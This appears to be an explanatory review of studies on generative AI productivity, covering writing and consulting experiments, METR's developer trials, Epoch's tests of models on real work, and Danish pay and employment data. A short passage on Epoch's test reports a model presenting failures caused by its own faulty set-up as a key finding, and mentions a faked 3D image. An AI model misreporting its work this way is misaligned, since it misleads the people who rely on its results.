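# What firm-level and task-level studies show about generative AI productivity gains

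## How much did AI help people with set writing and consulting tasks?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a written request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Within months, researchers were running experiments that compared people who did a task with such a tool to people who did the same task without it. Two of these experiments, one on professional writing and one on management consulting, became standard references in the debate about AI and productivity.

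Productivity is output per unit of input, but what counts as output and input differs for tasks, workers, firms and economies. For a single task, productivity usually means the number of tasks a person finishes in an hour, with quality measured separately. For a worker, it means the useful work done across a whole job, which may consist mostly of other tasks. For a firm, it is the value of output relative to labour and other inputs. For an economy, the common measure is output per hour worked. Economists also use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined.

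A gain at one of these levels may not carry over to the next. If a 40-hour week includes four hours of report writing, a tool that cuts writing time by 40% frees 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week. The employer benefits only if the worker does something useful with that time. Forecasters who estimate economic growth from task experiments have to make this kind of adjustment for millions of jobs.

A percentage saving in time also corresponds to a larger percentage gain in output per hour. If a task takes a fraction *s* less time than before, a worker can do 1/(1 − *s*) times as many in an hour. A 40% saving therefore means about 67% more tasks an hour (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67), a 25% saving means about 33% more, and a 50% saving doubles the rate. This conversion assumes that more tasks of the same kind are waiting and that the worker keeps up the new speed.

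Random assignment matters because people who take up a new tool tend to differ from people who do not. They may be more able or more ambitious, or have jobs that suit the tool. Comparing users with non-users would credit AI with the effects of these differences, a distortion known as a selection effect. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets the tool (or which tasks they can use it for, as in the later trial of experienced programmers by the evaluation organisation METR). With enough participants, the groups resemble each other in other respects, so a clear difference in their results comes from the tool. The result may still not hold for other people, tasks or versions of the tool.

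### Short writing assignments

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resource professionals and managers. Each did two writing tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes each. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 depending on the quality of their work. Experienced people from the same occupations graded every text from 1 to 7 without knowing which writers had used AI.

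All participants did the first task without ChatGPT. Half then had to register for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and could choose whether to use it on the second task. The other half had to register for Overleaf, a document editor of little use for the assignment, so that both groups had the same inconvenience of signing up.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the group with ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, a 40% reduction. At that speed, a person would complete about 67% more tasks an hour. Grades rose by 18%, or 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely grades usually spread). Multiplying the two gains would be a mistake because a grade on a seven-point scale doesn't measure the quantity of output, and the experiment didn't estimate the monetary value of an extra point.

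These averages compare people who were offered ChatGPT with people who were not. About 80% of the first group used it, but so did perhaps 10–20% of the control group, so Noy and Zhang treat their estimates as lower bounds on the effect of actual use. The offer changed whether 60–70% of participants used ChatGPT. If those participants account for all the time saved, they saved roughly 16 to 18 minutes each.

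A third of the treatment group reported handing in ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and most of the changes were superficial. People who spent longer editing did not get better grades. People who used ChatGPT also scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output, which the researchers had mixed in with the texts for grading. The experiment therefore largely measured how well GPT-3.5 itself could do these assignments.

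The assignments suited AI because each fitted into a short, self-contained prompt and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company and its customers. Noy and Zhang chose such tasks because anonymous people had to be able to do them online, and because checking the facts in hundreds of open-ended texts would have exhausted their budget for evaluators. In an ordinary job, however, a writer often has to work out what a document should say before writing it, and someone has to answer for its accuracy.

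If each AI-assisted text had needed five minutes of fact-checking, the time per task would have risen from 16 to 21 minutes, and the gain in tasks per hour would have dropped from about two-thirds to 29%. In MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy also expected smaller speed benefits in real work because people must check facts and write prompts, but gave no estimate.

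In a follow-up survey two weeks later, 34% of the treatment group said they had used ChatGPT in their job during the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the shares were 42% and 27%. Because the experiment introduced people to the tool at random, the gap is good evidence that unfamiliarity was limiting its use in early 2023. But users now rated its usefulness on the job at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of non-users said it was not useful in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

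### Consulting tasks inside and outside the frontier

A larger experiment tested what happens when professionals use AI on work that the model does badly, which the writing tasks could not show. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that admits around 1% of applicants. The study first circulated as a working paper in September 2023 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026), and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026. All its results are for GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, when it was the most capable model available.

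The study's main idea is the "jagged frontier" of its title, the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does badly. To test both sides, the researchers gave 385 of the consultants a set of product-development tasks that GPT-4 could handle, and gave the other 373 a business case that it would get wrong. Within each group, every consultant first did a comparable task without AI and was then randomly assigned to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Honest effort counted towards participants' annual bonus, and the worst 5% lost that credit.

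In the product-development set, consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it through to launch. The 18 parts included proposing ten ideas, segmenting the market, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire employees. Three human graders scored each answer from 1 to 10. In the business case, consultants made a single recommendation to a chief executive, which was either right or wrong.

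| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product development** | | | |
| Average quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of the 18 parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last part | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Business case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

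On product development, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more parts and took 25.1% less time, averaged over the two AI conditions. The time saving is equivalent to about 34% more output per hour. The two figures describe the same gain in speed and should not be added. The rise in completed parts is smaller because the set had only 18 parts and the control group already finished 82% of them, so completing every part would have been a rise of only 21%.

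Graders also gave the AI users' answers higher marks, by 32% on average (33.9% with the overview and 29.9% without it). Summaries of the study often report a quality gain of 40% or more, but that figure comes from the working paper and the journal article does not support it. The AI users scored higher with every type of marker, but the percentage varied with the marker and is not a reliable measure of the gain. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same answers, the gains were 19% and 17.1%. GPT-4 gave the control group 7.1 out of 10 where the human graders gave 4.4, so an almost equal gain in points was a smaller percentage. Design students with experience in footwear, who marked only the creativity of the shoe ideas, scored the AI users' ideas 14% and 11.7% higher.

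For the business case, the researchers wanted a problem that nobody could solve by pasting the instructions into GPT-4. They started from the cases that BCG uses in job interviews. Participants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to say which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but careful reading of the interviews revealed details that changed what the numbers meant. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions, the data and the interviews. The team tested both sets of tasks several times beforehand to make sure that each fell on the intended side of the frontier.

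Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly. Those with AI averaged roughly 65%, about 19 percentage points lower. The "19% less likely" in the article's abstract is this percentage-point difference; the relative drop is 23%. The share of wrong recommendations more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the errors to overreliance, and two of their other measurements fit that explanation. Consultants with AI spent 18% to 30% less time on a case that rewarded slow reading. Graders who did not know the right answer also found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A consultant checking these drafts for signs of weak work, such as gaps in the reasoning or a muddled structure, would have found fewer of them, although the conclusions were wrong more often.

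Consultants who also received an overview of prompt writing did no better. They were right 60% of the time, against 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 alone, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level and may be due to chance. Training in how to get good output from a model apparently does not by itself teach people when to doubt it.

The researchers built the case so that GPT-4 would fail, and nearly two-thirds of the AI users still got it right. The loss of 19 points therefore measures how often skilled people follow a model into an error, not how often consulting work contains such errors. Whether a consultant would gain from GPT-4 over a whole project depends on the share of tasks outside the frontier and on how much harm a wrong recommendation would do, and the experiment measured neither.

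### Who gained most

The writing experiment supports the common reading that AI mainly helps the less skilled, for quality but not for speed. People who scored well on the first task tended to score well on the second, though the correlation was weaker among those with access to ChatGPT (0.14) than in the control group (0.41). Weak writers gained one to two points on the seven-point scale, while strong writers' grades stayed the same. Both saved about ten minutes, so an employer who cares mostly about speed would gain about as much from strong writers using ChatGPT as from weak ones.

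The narrowing has a fairly mechanical explanation. If most people hand in the model's text with few changes, their grades will cluster around the grade that text would get on its own, which was an improvement for weak writers and little change for strong ones. The narrowing therefore doesn't show that anyone became a better writer.

At BCG, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first task improved more with GPT-4 than those in the top half, though both groups improved substantially. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers only consultants who had AI and ranks them by a single earlier task. Some will have scored in the bottom half through bad luck and would have done better on the next task even without AI. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing AI users with a control group. BCG also rejects 99 of every 100 applicants, so even the consultants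 in its bottom half are skilled.

Other studies differ on whether weaker or stronger performers benefit more from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found large gains for novice call-centre staff and minimal gains for experienced staff. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also discuss a study of law examinations by Choi and Schwarcz, in which weak students benefited enormously from AI and strong students did worse with it. By contrast, Otis and colleagues found that among small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya, high performers benefited from AI-generated advice, while low performers tended to do worse when they followed it.

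These findings may differ because some tasks leave more for the person to do after the AI has responded. A press release from a chatbot is nearly finished, so the user's skill adds little. But a business owner who gets advice from a chatbot still has to judge which suggestions suit the business and carry them out. If so, AI narrows performance gaps when its output can be used as it is, and may widen them when the result depends on the user's judgement.

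### The frontier in late 2026

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and the exact boundary that the BCG experiment found in 2023 is of historical interest, but the unevenness across tasks may have lasted. The most direct recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and has been testing models on its own staff's work.

In the version of the test that Epoch published in October 2026, six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Staff judged the output by the standards they apply to colleagues.

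*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. Both models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. When Fable 5.1 was given many examples and asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

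Another failure closely resembles the BCG business case. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading only the write-up would have had little reason to suspect a fault in the set-up.

In November 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. AI's abilities are therefore still uneven, at least for this kind of work, though they have improved a lot. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and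 its staff now partly automate that step.

Models also differ in where they fail. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. A worker who has learned where one model fails may have to learn this again after switching to another. Checking a model's work can also require expertise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which concerns a test built from freelance projects, gives the example of a fake 3D image by GPT-5.5. To catch it, someone has to open the project file and inspect the geometry.

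Epoch's test covers only a handful of tasks at one small research organisation, whose staff set the standard and did the marking. More importantly, the models worked alone, whereas the experiments of 2023 measured people working with a model. A draft that meets 65% of the standard could save an employee most of a day, or it could waste more time than it saves if the remaining faults are hard to find. Epoch's scores don't measure this effect on employees' time.

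## Why did experienced programmers take longer with AI, and is that still true?

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use early-2025 AI tools. That result probably no longer holds. A second METR experiment suggested that AI saved developers time, but many were by then unwilling to work without it, and METR could not say how large the gain was.

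Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster. In a study by Peng and colleagues, participants finished 56% faster with AI, but their task was to write a very basic web server, a self-contained exercise that probably resembled much of the model's training data. Other studies used real work but counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase without developers getting more useful work done. METR therefore had developers define their tasks first, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for and measured how many hours each task took.

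### How the 2025 trial worked

The participants contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that would take up to about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

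When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant that can search and change files, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They typically recorded their screens while working. They submitted each finished task as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that another developer reviews, and reported their total time, including time spent on any corrections after the review.

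Chance left the tasks slightly unbalanced. Developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for the tasks that ended up allowing it, and 106 minutes for the others. In the raw averages, the AI tasks took 34% longer. To correct for difficulty, Becker and colleagues estimated this equation:

log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which gives the 19% increase. METR (2026) reports a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

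For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed they had needed 80. The trial's estimate is 119 minutes, or about 16% fewer tasks an hour. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting time savings of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

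### What might have caused the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other nine. Much of this evidence comes from interviews or from comparing small subgroups of tasks, and the researchers call it speculative.

The developers' own expertise left AI less room to help. They slowed down more on familiar kinds of task and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer, using an unfamiliar feature of the version-control system Git, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said AI had no chance of outperforming them in a specialised part of the code that they maintained. Some of the developers' knowledge was unwritten, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working.

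Developers also reported that AI did worse in large, complex projects, where it sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the recordings METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time on tasks that allowed AI reviewing and cleaning up its output.

These factors explain why AI helped so little, but not why the developers lost time, since they were free to stop using it. Over-optimism could explain the loss, because people who believe that a tool saves them a fifth of their time have little reason to stop using it.

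The table gives the evidence on the other 15 candidates.

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Unclear** | |
| Overuse of AI because of the experiment | Some developers reported this, but those who used AI as normal slowed down by a similar amount |
| Unrepresentative tasks | Tasks were smaller than usual and perhaps better defined, which could favour either the AI or the developer |
| More ambitious work with AI | Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, possibly by chance; those who reported doing extra work slowed down less |
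| Order of tasks | Developers chose the order after the coin flip, but none reported saving one kind for when they had more energy |
| Choosing ease over speed | 69% kept using Cursor after the study; reports about effort were mixed |
| Poor first versions | Corrections after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that may be due to chance |
| Weak skills with AI | Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others |
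| Waiting for AI | About 4% of time on recorded AI tasks |
| Not getting the best out of the models | Developers had the models generate little text, but so did participants in studies that found gains |
| **Unlikely** | |
| Unfamiliar editor | Developers with comparable editors in both conditions still took 24% longer |
| Ignoring the assignment | Developers used AI in 3 of 54 recorded tasks that forbade it, and did without it in 16% of those that allowed it |
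| Unfinished tasks | Developers who completed all their assigned tasks still took 21% longer |
| Misreported time | Recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from reported times on the same tasks |
| Choice of statistical method | Four other methods gave similar results |
| Outdated models | Developers mostly used models that were among the best at the time |

Random assignment of 246 tasks supports a conclusion about the 16 developers in the study, although the confidence interval includes a slowdown as small as 2%. With so few participants, the study is much weaker evidence about other programmers. Becker and colleagues don't claim that their participants represent most software work, and they say that AI could save substantial time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

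Another objection is that more than half of the developers had never used Cursor before. But the result hardly changed when METR left out each developer's first eight AI tasks, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with the tool. The only developer with more than 50 hours of practice worked faster with AI. That may be because Cursor takes a long time to master, or because this developer had become slower without it, but one person's results are not enough to tell.

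Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, also doubts that inexperience was a major cause. Denicola is the sole active maintainer of jsdom, a project that recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript, and completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. Two of the nine took far longer than estimated. A performance problem estimated at 30 minutes took more than four hours, as did a set of tests estimated at one hour. Denicola does not treat these overruns as proof, because some estimates for the tasks without AI were wrong too.

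The AI agent did not follow the project's conventions despite many examples in neighbouring folders, and it got stuck in loops over simple formatting errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that the relevant web standard does not contain. Denicola found repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything was a kind of game, but thinks it was no faster. This may partly explain why developers misjudged how long their work took.

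### The rerun

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the experiment had not produced a reliable answer. The study included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

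| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time. The notation has caused confusion, partly because METR's post describes the result as "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. Denicola's essay uses the opposite convention, giving the interval for the 2025 slowdown as −40% to −2%. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, also corrects posts that presented the rerun as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The 18% figure covers only the ten returning developers, and both late-2025 intervals include zero.

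The larger problem was who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers now said they would not want to do half of their work without AI. If those who refused to take part were the ones AI helped most, the results would understate the gain. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse, since developers had less incentive to work without AI, but METR thinks the main reason was that they expected more from AI.

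Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Suppose a developer has one such task and eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%. AI would cut the total from 36 hours to about 17, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the measured saving is 5%.

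Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest of these tasks, the ones they did finish would make work without AI look faster than it was.

By late 2025, a developer could hand a task to an AI agent and do something else while it ran, which made time records unreliable. If the agent works on one task for an hour while the developer works on another, the developer could record that hour under either task or both. Depending on which they choose, AI may look slower or faster than it is.

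METR concludes that the measured savings are probably a lower bound and that developers were probably getting more out of AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The argument for a lower bound depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up most. Participants in the first trial were badly wrong about the average effect, which is a reason for caution. However, a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two is easier to recognise than one on which it saves ten minutes.

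### Faster work and more valuable work

AI can also change which tasks people choose to do. A speed gain means a given task takes less time, while a value gain means people produce more useful work overall. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request. Without AI, the engineer produces four of each. If AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests in the same day.

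The size of the speed gain depends on which day's work is measured. The original four documents and four pull requests now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's output would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

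The choice of measure matters more when the change in speed is larger. If a pull request took five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the gain would be 67% on the old mix of tasks and 200% on the new one, while value would rise by 124%. These rankings assume that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

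In an extreme case, a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the week was worth little more than a week without AI. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks".

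Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. The two gains can differ because, for example, an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data would have taken much longer to build without AI but may not be important to the project.

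METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have unusual views about AI. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but did not. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, reported the smallest value gains of any subgroup. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

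Respondents also put their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3x. Participants in METR's first trial, working at about that time, had a similar belief. They thought AI cut their time by 20%, which would mean completing 1.25 times as many tasks an hour. Their measured rate was 0.84 times what it would have been without AI, so the similarity between the two groups' estimates is little reason to think either is accurate. Because the groups consisted of different people, researchers can't correct the 2026 answers by subtracting the 2025 error.

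### A newer model against an older one

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published in November 2026, avoids some of the rerun's problems. All participants had AI and worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

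A newer model's advantage may be smaller in ordinary work than in making a script run faster, where the goal is clearly defined and the result is easy to measure. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title partly by studying an interruption from 12 June to 1 July 2026, when a US export-control directive cut off all customers' access to Fable 5. It compared how often projects accepted pull requests from Fable 5 users and from other developers before, during and after the interruption, and it also followed developers through eight upgrades to newer models. This finding does not contradict METR's, because acceptance rates do not measure how long the work took.

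The 1.8x figure is the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with unaided work. If Opus 4.6 doubles people's speed on this task, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 instead makes the task take 19% longer, as the tools of early 2025 did in METR's first trial, the figure for Fable 5 is about 1.5.

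## Do the gains show up in pay, employment and firms' output?

The experiments described so far end when a person finishes a task. The employer may then fill the saved time with other work or hire fewer people, and may or may not share the gain with staff. Researchers have to follow workers and firms for months or years to see these effects. The most detailed study of this kind, from Denmark, found no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours by the end of 2024.

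### Danish workers' pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations where a chatbot could save substantial time on some of the work. The occupations include software development, accounting, journalism, office clerical work and teaching. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to take part in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 gave complete answers each time, and those in the second round worked at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers matched the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

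Chatbots were common in these jobs by then. About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use them, and 6% banned them. Where the employer had done nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and gave training, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily, and 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

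Chatbot users earn more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed, so the gap doesn't by itself show that chatbots raised their pay. After adjusting for occupation, age, gender and experience, users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users at workplaces without encouragement. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in non-users' pay from the change in users' pay:

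effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Suppose non-users' pay rises from 100 to 105 while users' pay rises from 109 to 114.45. Users still earn 9% more, but both groups' pay has risen 5%, so the estimated effect in percentage terms is zero. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. Users' earnings were growing slightly faster before November 2022, and the main estimates adjust for this.

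Those estimates centre on zero and rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2%. The 2025 version of the paper, whose abstract appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found no gain or loss, and it ruled out effects larger than 1%.

The 2025 version also reported an average time saving of 2.8%, or about an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. If employers had passed the full saving on to workers, pay would have risen by nearly 3%, enough to show up in either version's estimates. If they had passed on a third, pay would have risen by 0.9%, too little to distinguish from zero in either version.

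Averages could hide gains among the heaviest users, so the researchers looked at those users separately. They found no change in earnings for people who used chatbots daily, had started by late 2023, or reported saving more than an hour a day. They also found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

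### New tasks and new occupations

Most users (85%) said they used the time they saved for other work tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks created by AI where the employer had no chatbot initiative, and about 17% where it did.

Many of these tasks involved using a chatbot to produce something, such as marketing copy. But quality review, ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work, and integrating the tools into the workplace made up another 26%. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work, largely monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

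Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation grew by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' hours did. The pattern was strongest in IT support, followed by office work, both of which people can enter without a licence or a specific degree. It did not appear among teachers or accountants.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may give newcomers access to expertise they lack. They also acknowledge the reverse possibility, that people who have just changed jobs find a chatbot especially useful.

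AI users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This gap does not measure the effect of AI, because people often change occupation for better pay and most of the comparison group did not change occupation. Comparing these users with non-users who made similar moves would be more informative.

### Why pay may not follow productivity

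In a competitive labour market, pay should rise when workers become more productive with a tool that anyone can buy, because other employers would pay for that skill and the current employer would have to match their offers. If the gain depends on the employer's own system and training, the employer can keep more of it. The Danish study found no rise in pay in either case.

Fixed pay scales may partly explain the results for teachers, who have collective agreements, but they cannot explain the results for software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate individually. Pay also varied widely among otherwise similar workers over the period. Employers may not know who has become faster, particularly if staff use chatbots on their own initiative. Some workers may accept the same pay because a chatbot makes the job easier or more pleasant. Others may be overestimating how much time they save,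 as METR's programmers did.

The study cannot show whether firms produced more as chatbots spread, because its records of firms' finances end in 2022. If an employer kept the whole gain as profit, or used it to improve a service without charging more, pay and hours would look the same as they do in the Danish data.

The comparison could also miss effects that users and non-users share. If chatbots lowered pay for everyone in an occupation, the gap between the two groups would stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard think any such effect is small, because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of the economy's hours and earnings, and almost no non-users reported any effect on their pay.

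A more serious limitation is that the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. Most respondents were using a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, for parts of their work, so the results are evidence about that kind of use.

### The dispute over entry-level jobs

Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI had fallen sharply since 2022. In the first version of the paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. This is the best-known evidence that AI is already displacing workers, but the researchers ranked occupations by what AI could do in them and did not observe which employers had adopted it.

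Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but it was not concentrated at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The share of early-career workers changed in the same way at these workplaces as elsewhere, and so did total hours. The estimates rule out differences of more than about a third of a percentage point in the share and 2% in hours.

They then calculated how much of the national decline chatbots could explain at most. About 43% of workplaces encouraged their use. If each had cut its early-career share by the largest amount compatible with the data, the national share would have fallen by

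0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points.

The share actually fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%. Adoption could therefore explain a little under a quarter of the fall, though the central estimate is that it explains none.

This is good evidence against the simplest account, in which firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors. It is weaker evidence against other ways AI could reduce entry-level hiring. For example, an employer might postpone hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, whether or not its staff use chatbots now. The calculation also assumes no effect at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use, where many people used chatbots anyway.

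A Danish result also doesn't settle what happened in the United States. Other researchers question the American evidence on different grounds, including Frank and colleagues in *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). If Frank and colleagues are right that the decline began before ChatGPT, part of it must have another cause, such as the wider economy.

### How review and coordination absorb the gains

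Gains on a task carry over most directly to a worker's overall output when that task makes up most of the job. In the call-centre study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, a company gave about 5,000 customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who did not. The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14% on average and by about a third for novices. Agents could use a suggested reply without waiting for a colleague. But faster work doesn't increase the number of customers who need help, so the company would gain mainly from needing fewer hours of work or giving better service.

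*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomly selected which of more than 7,000 workers at dozens of firms got Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meeting software. Those who used it spent roughly two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the number or type of tasks workers did. Workers mainly used Copilot where they did not have to coordinate with anyone, such as in answering email. Office workers usually need other people's agreement to shorten a meeting or drop a reporting step.

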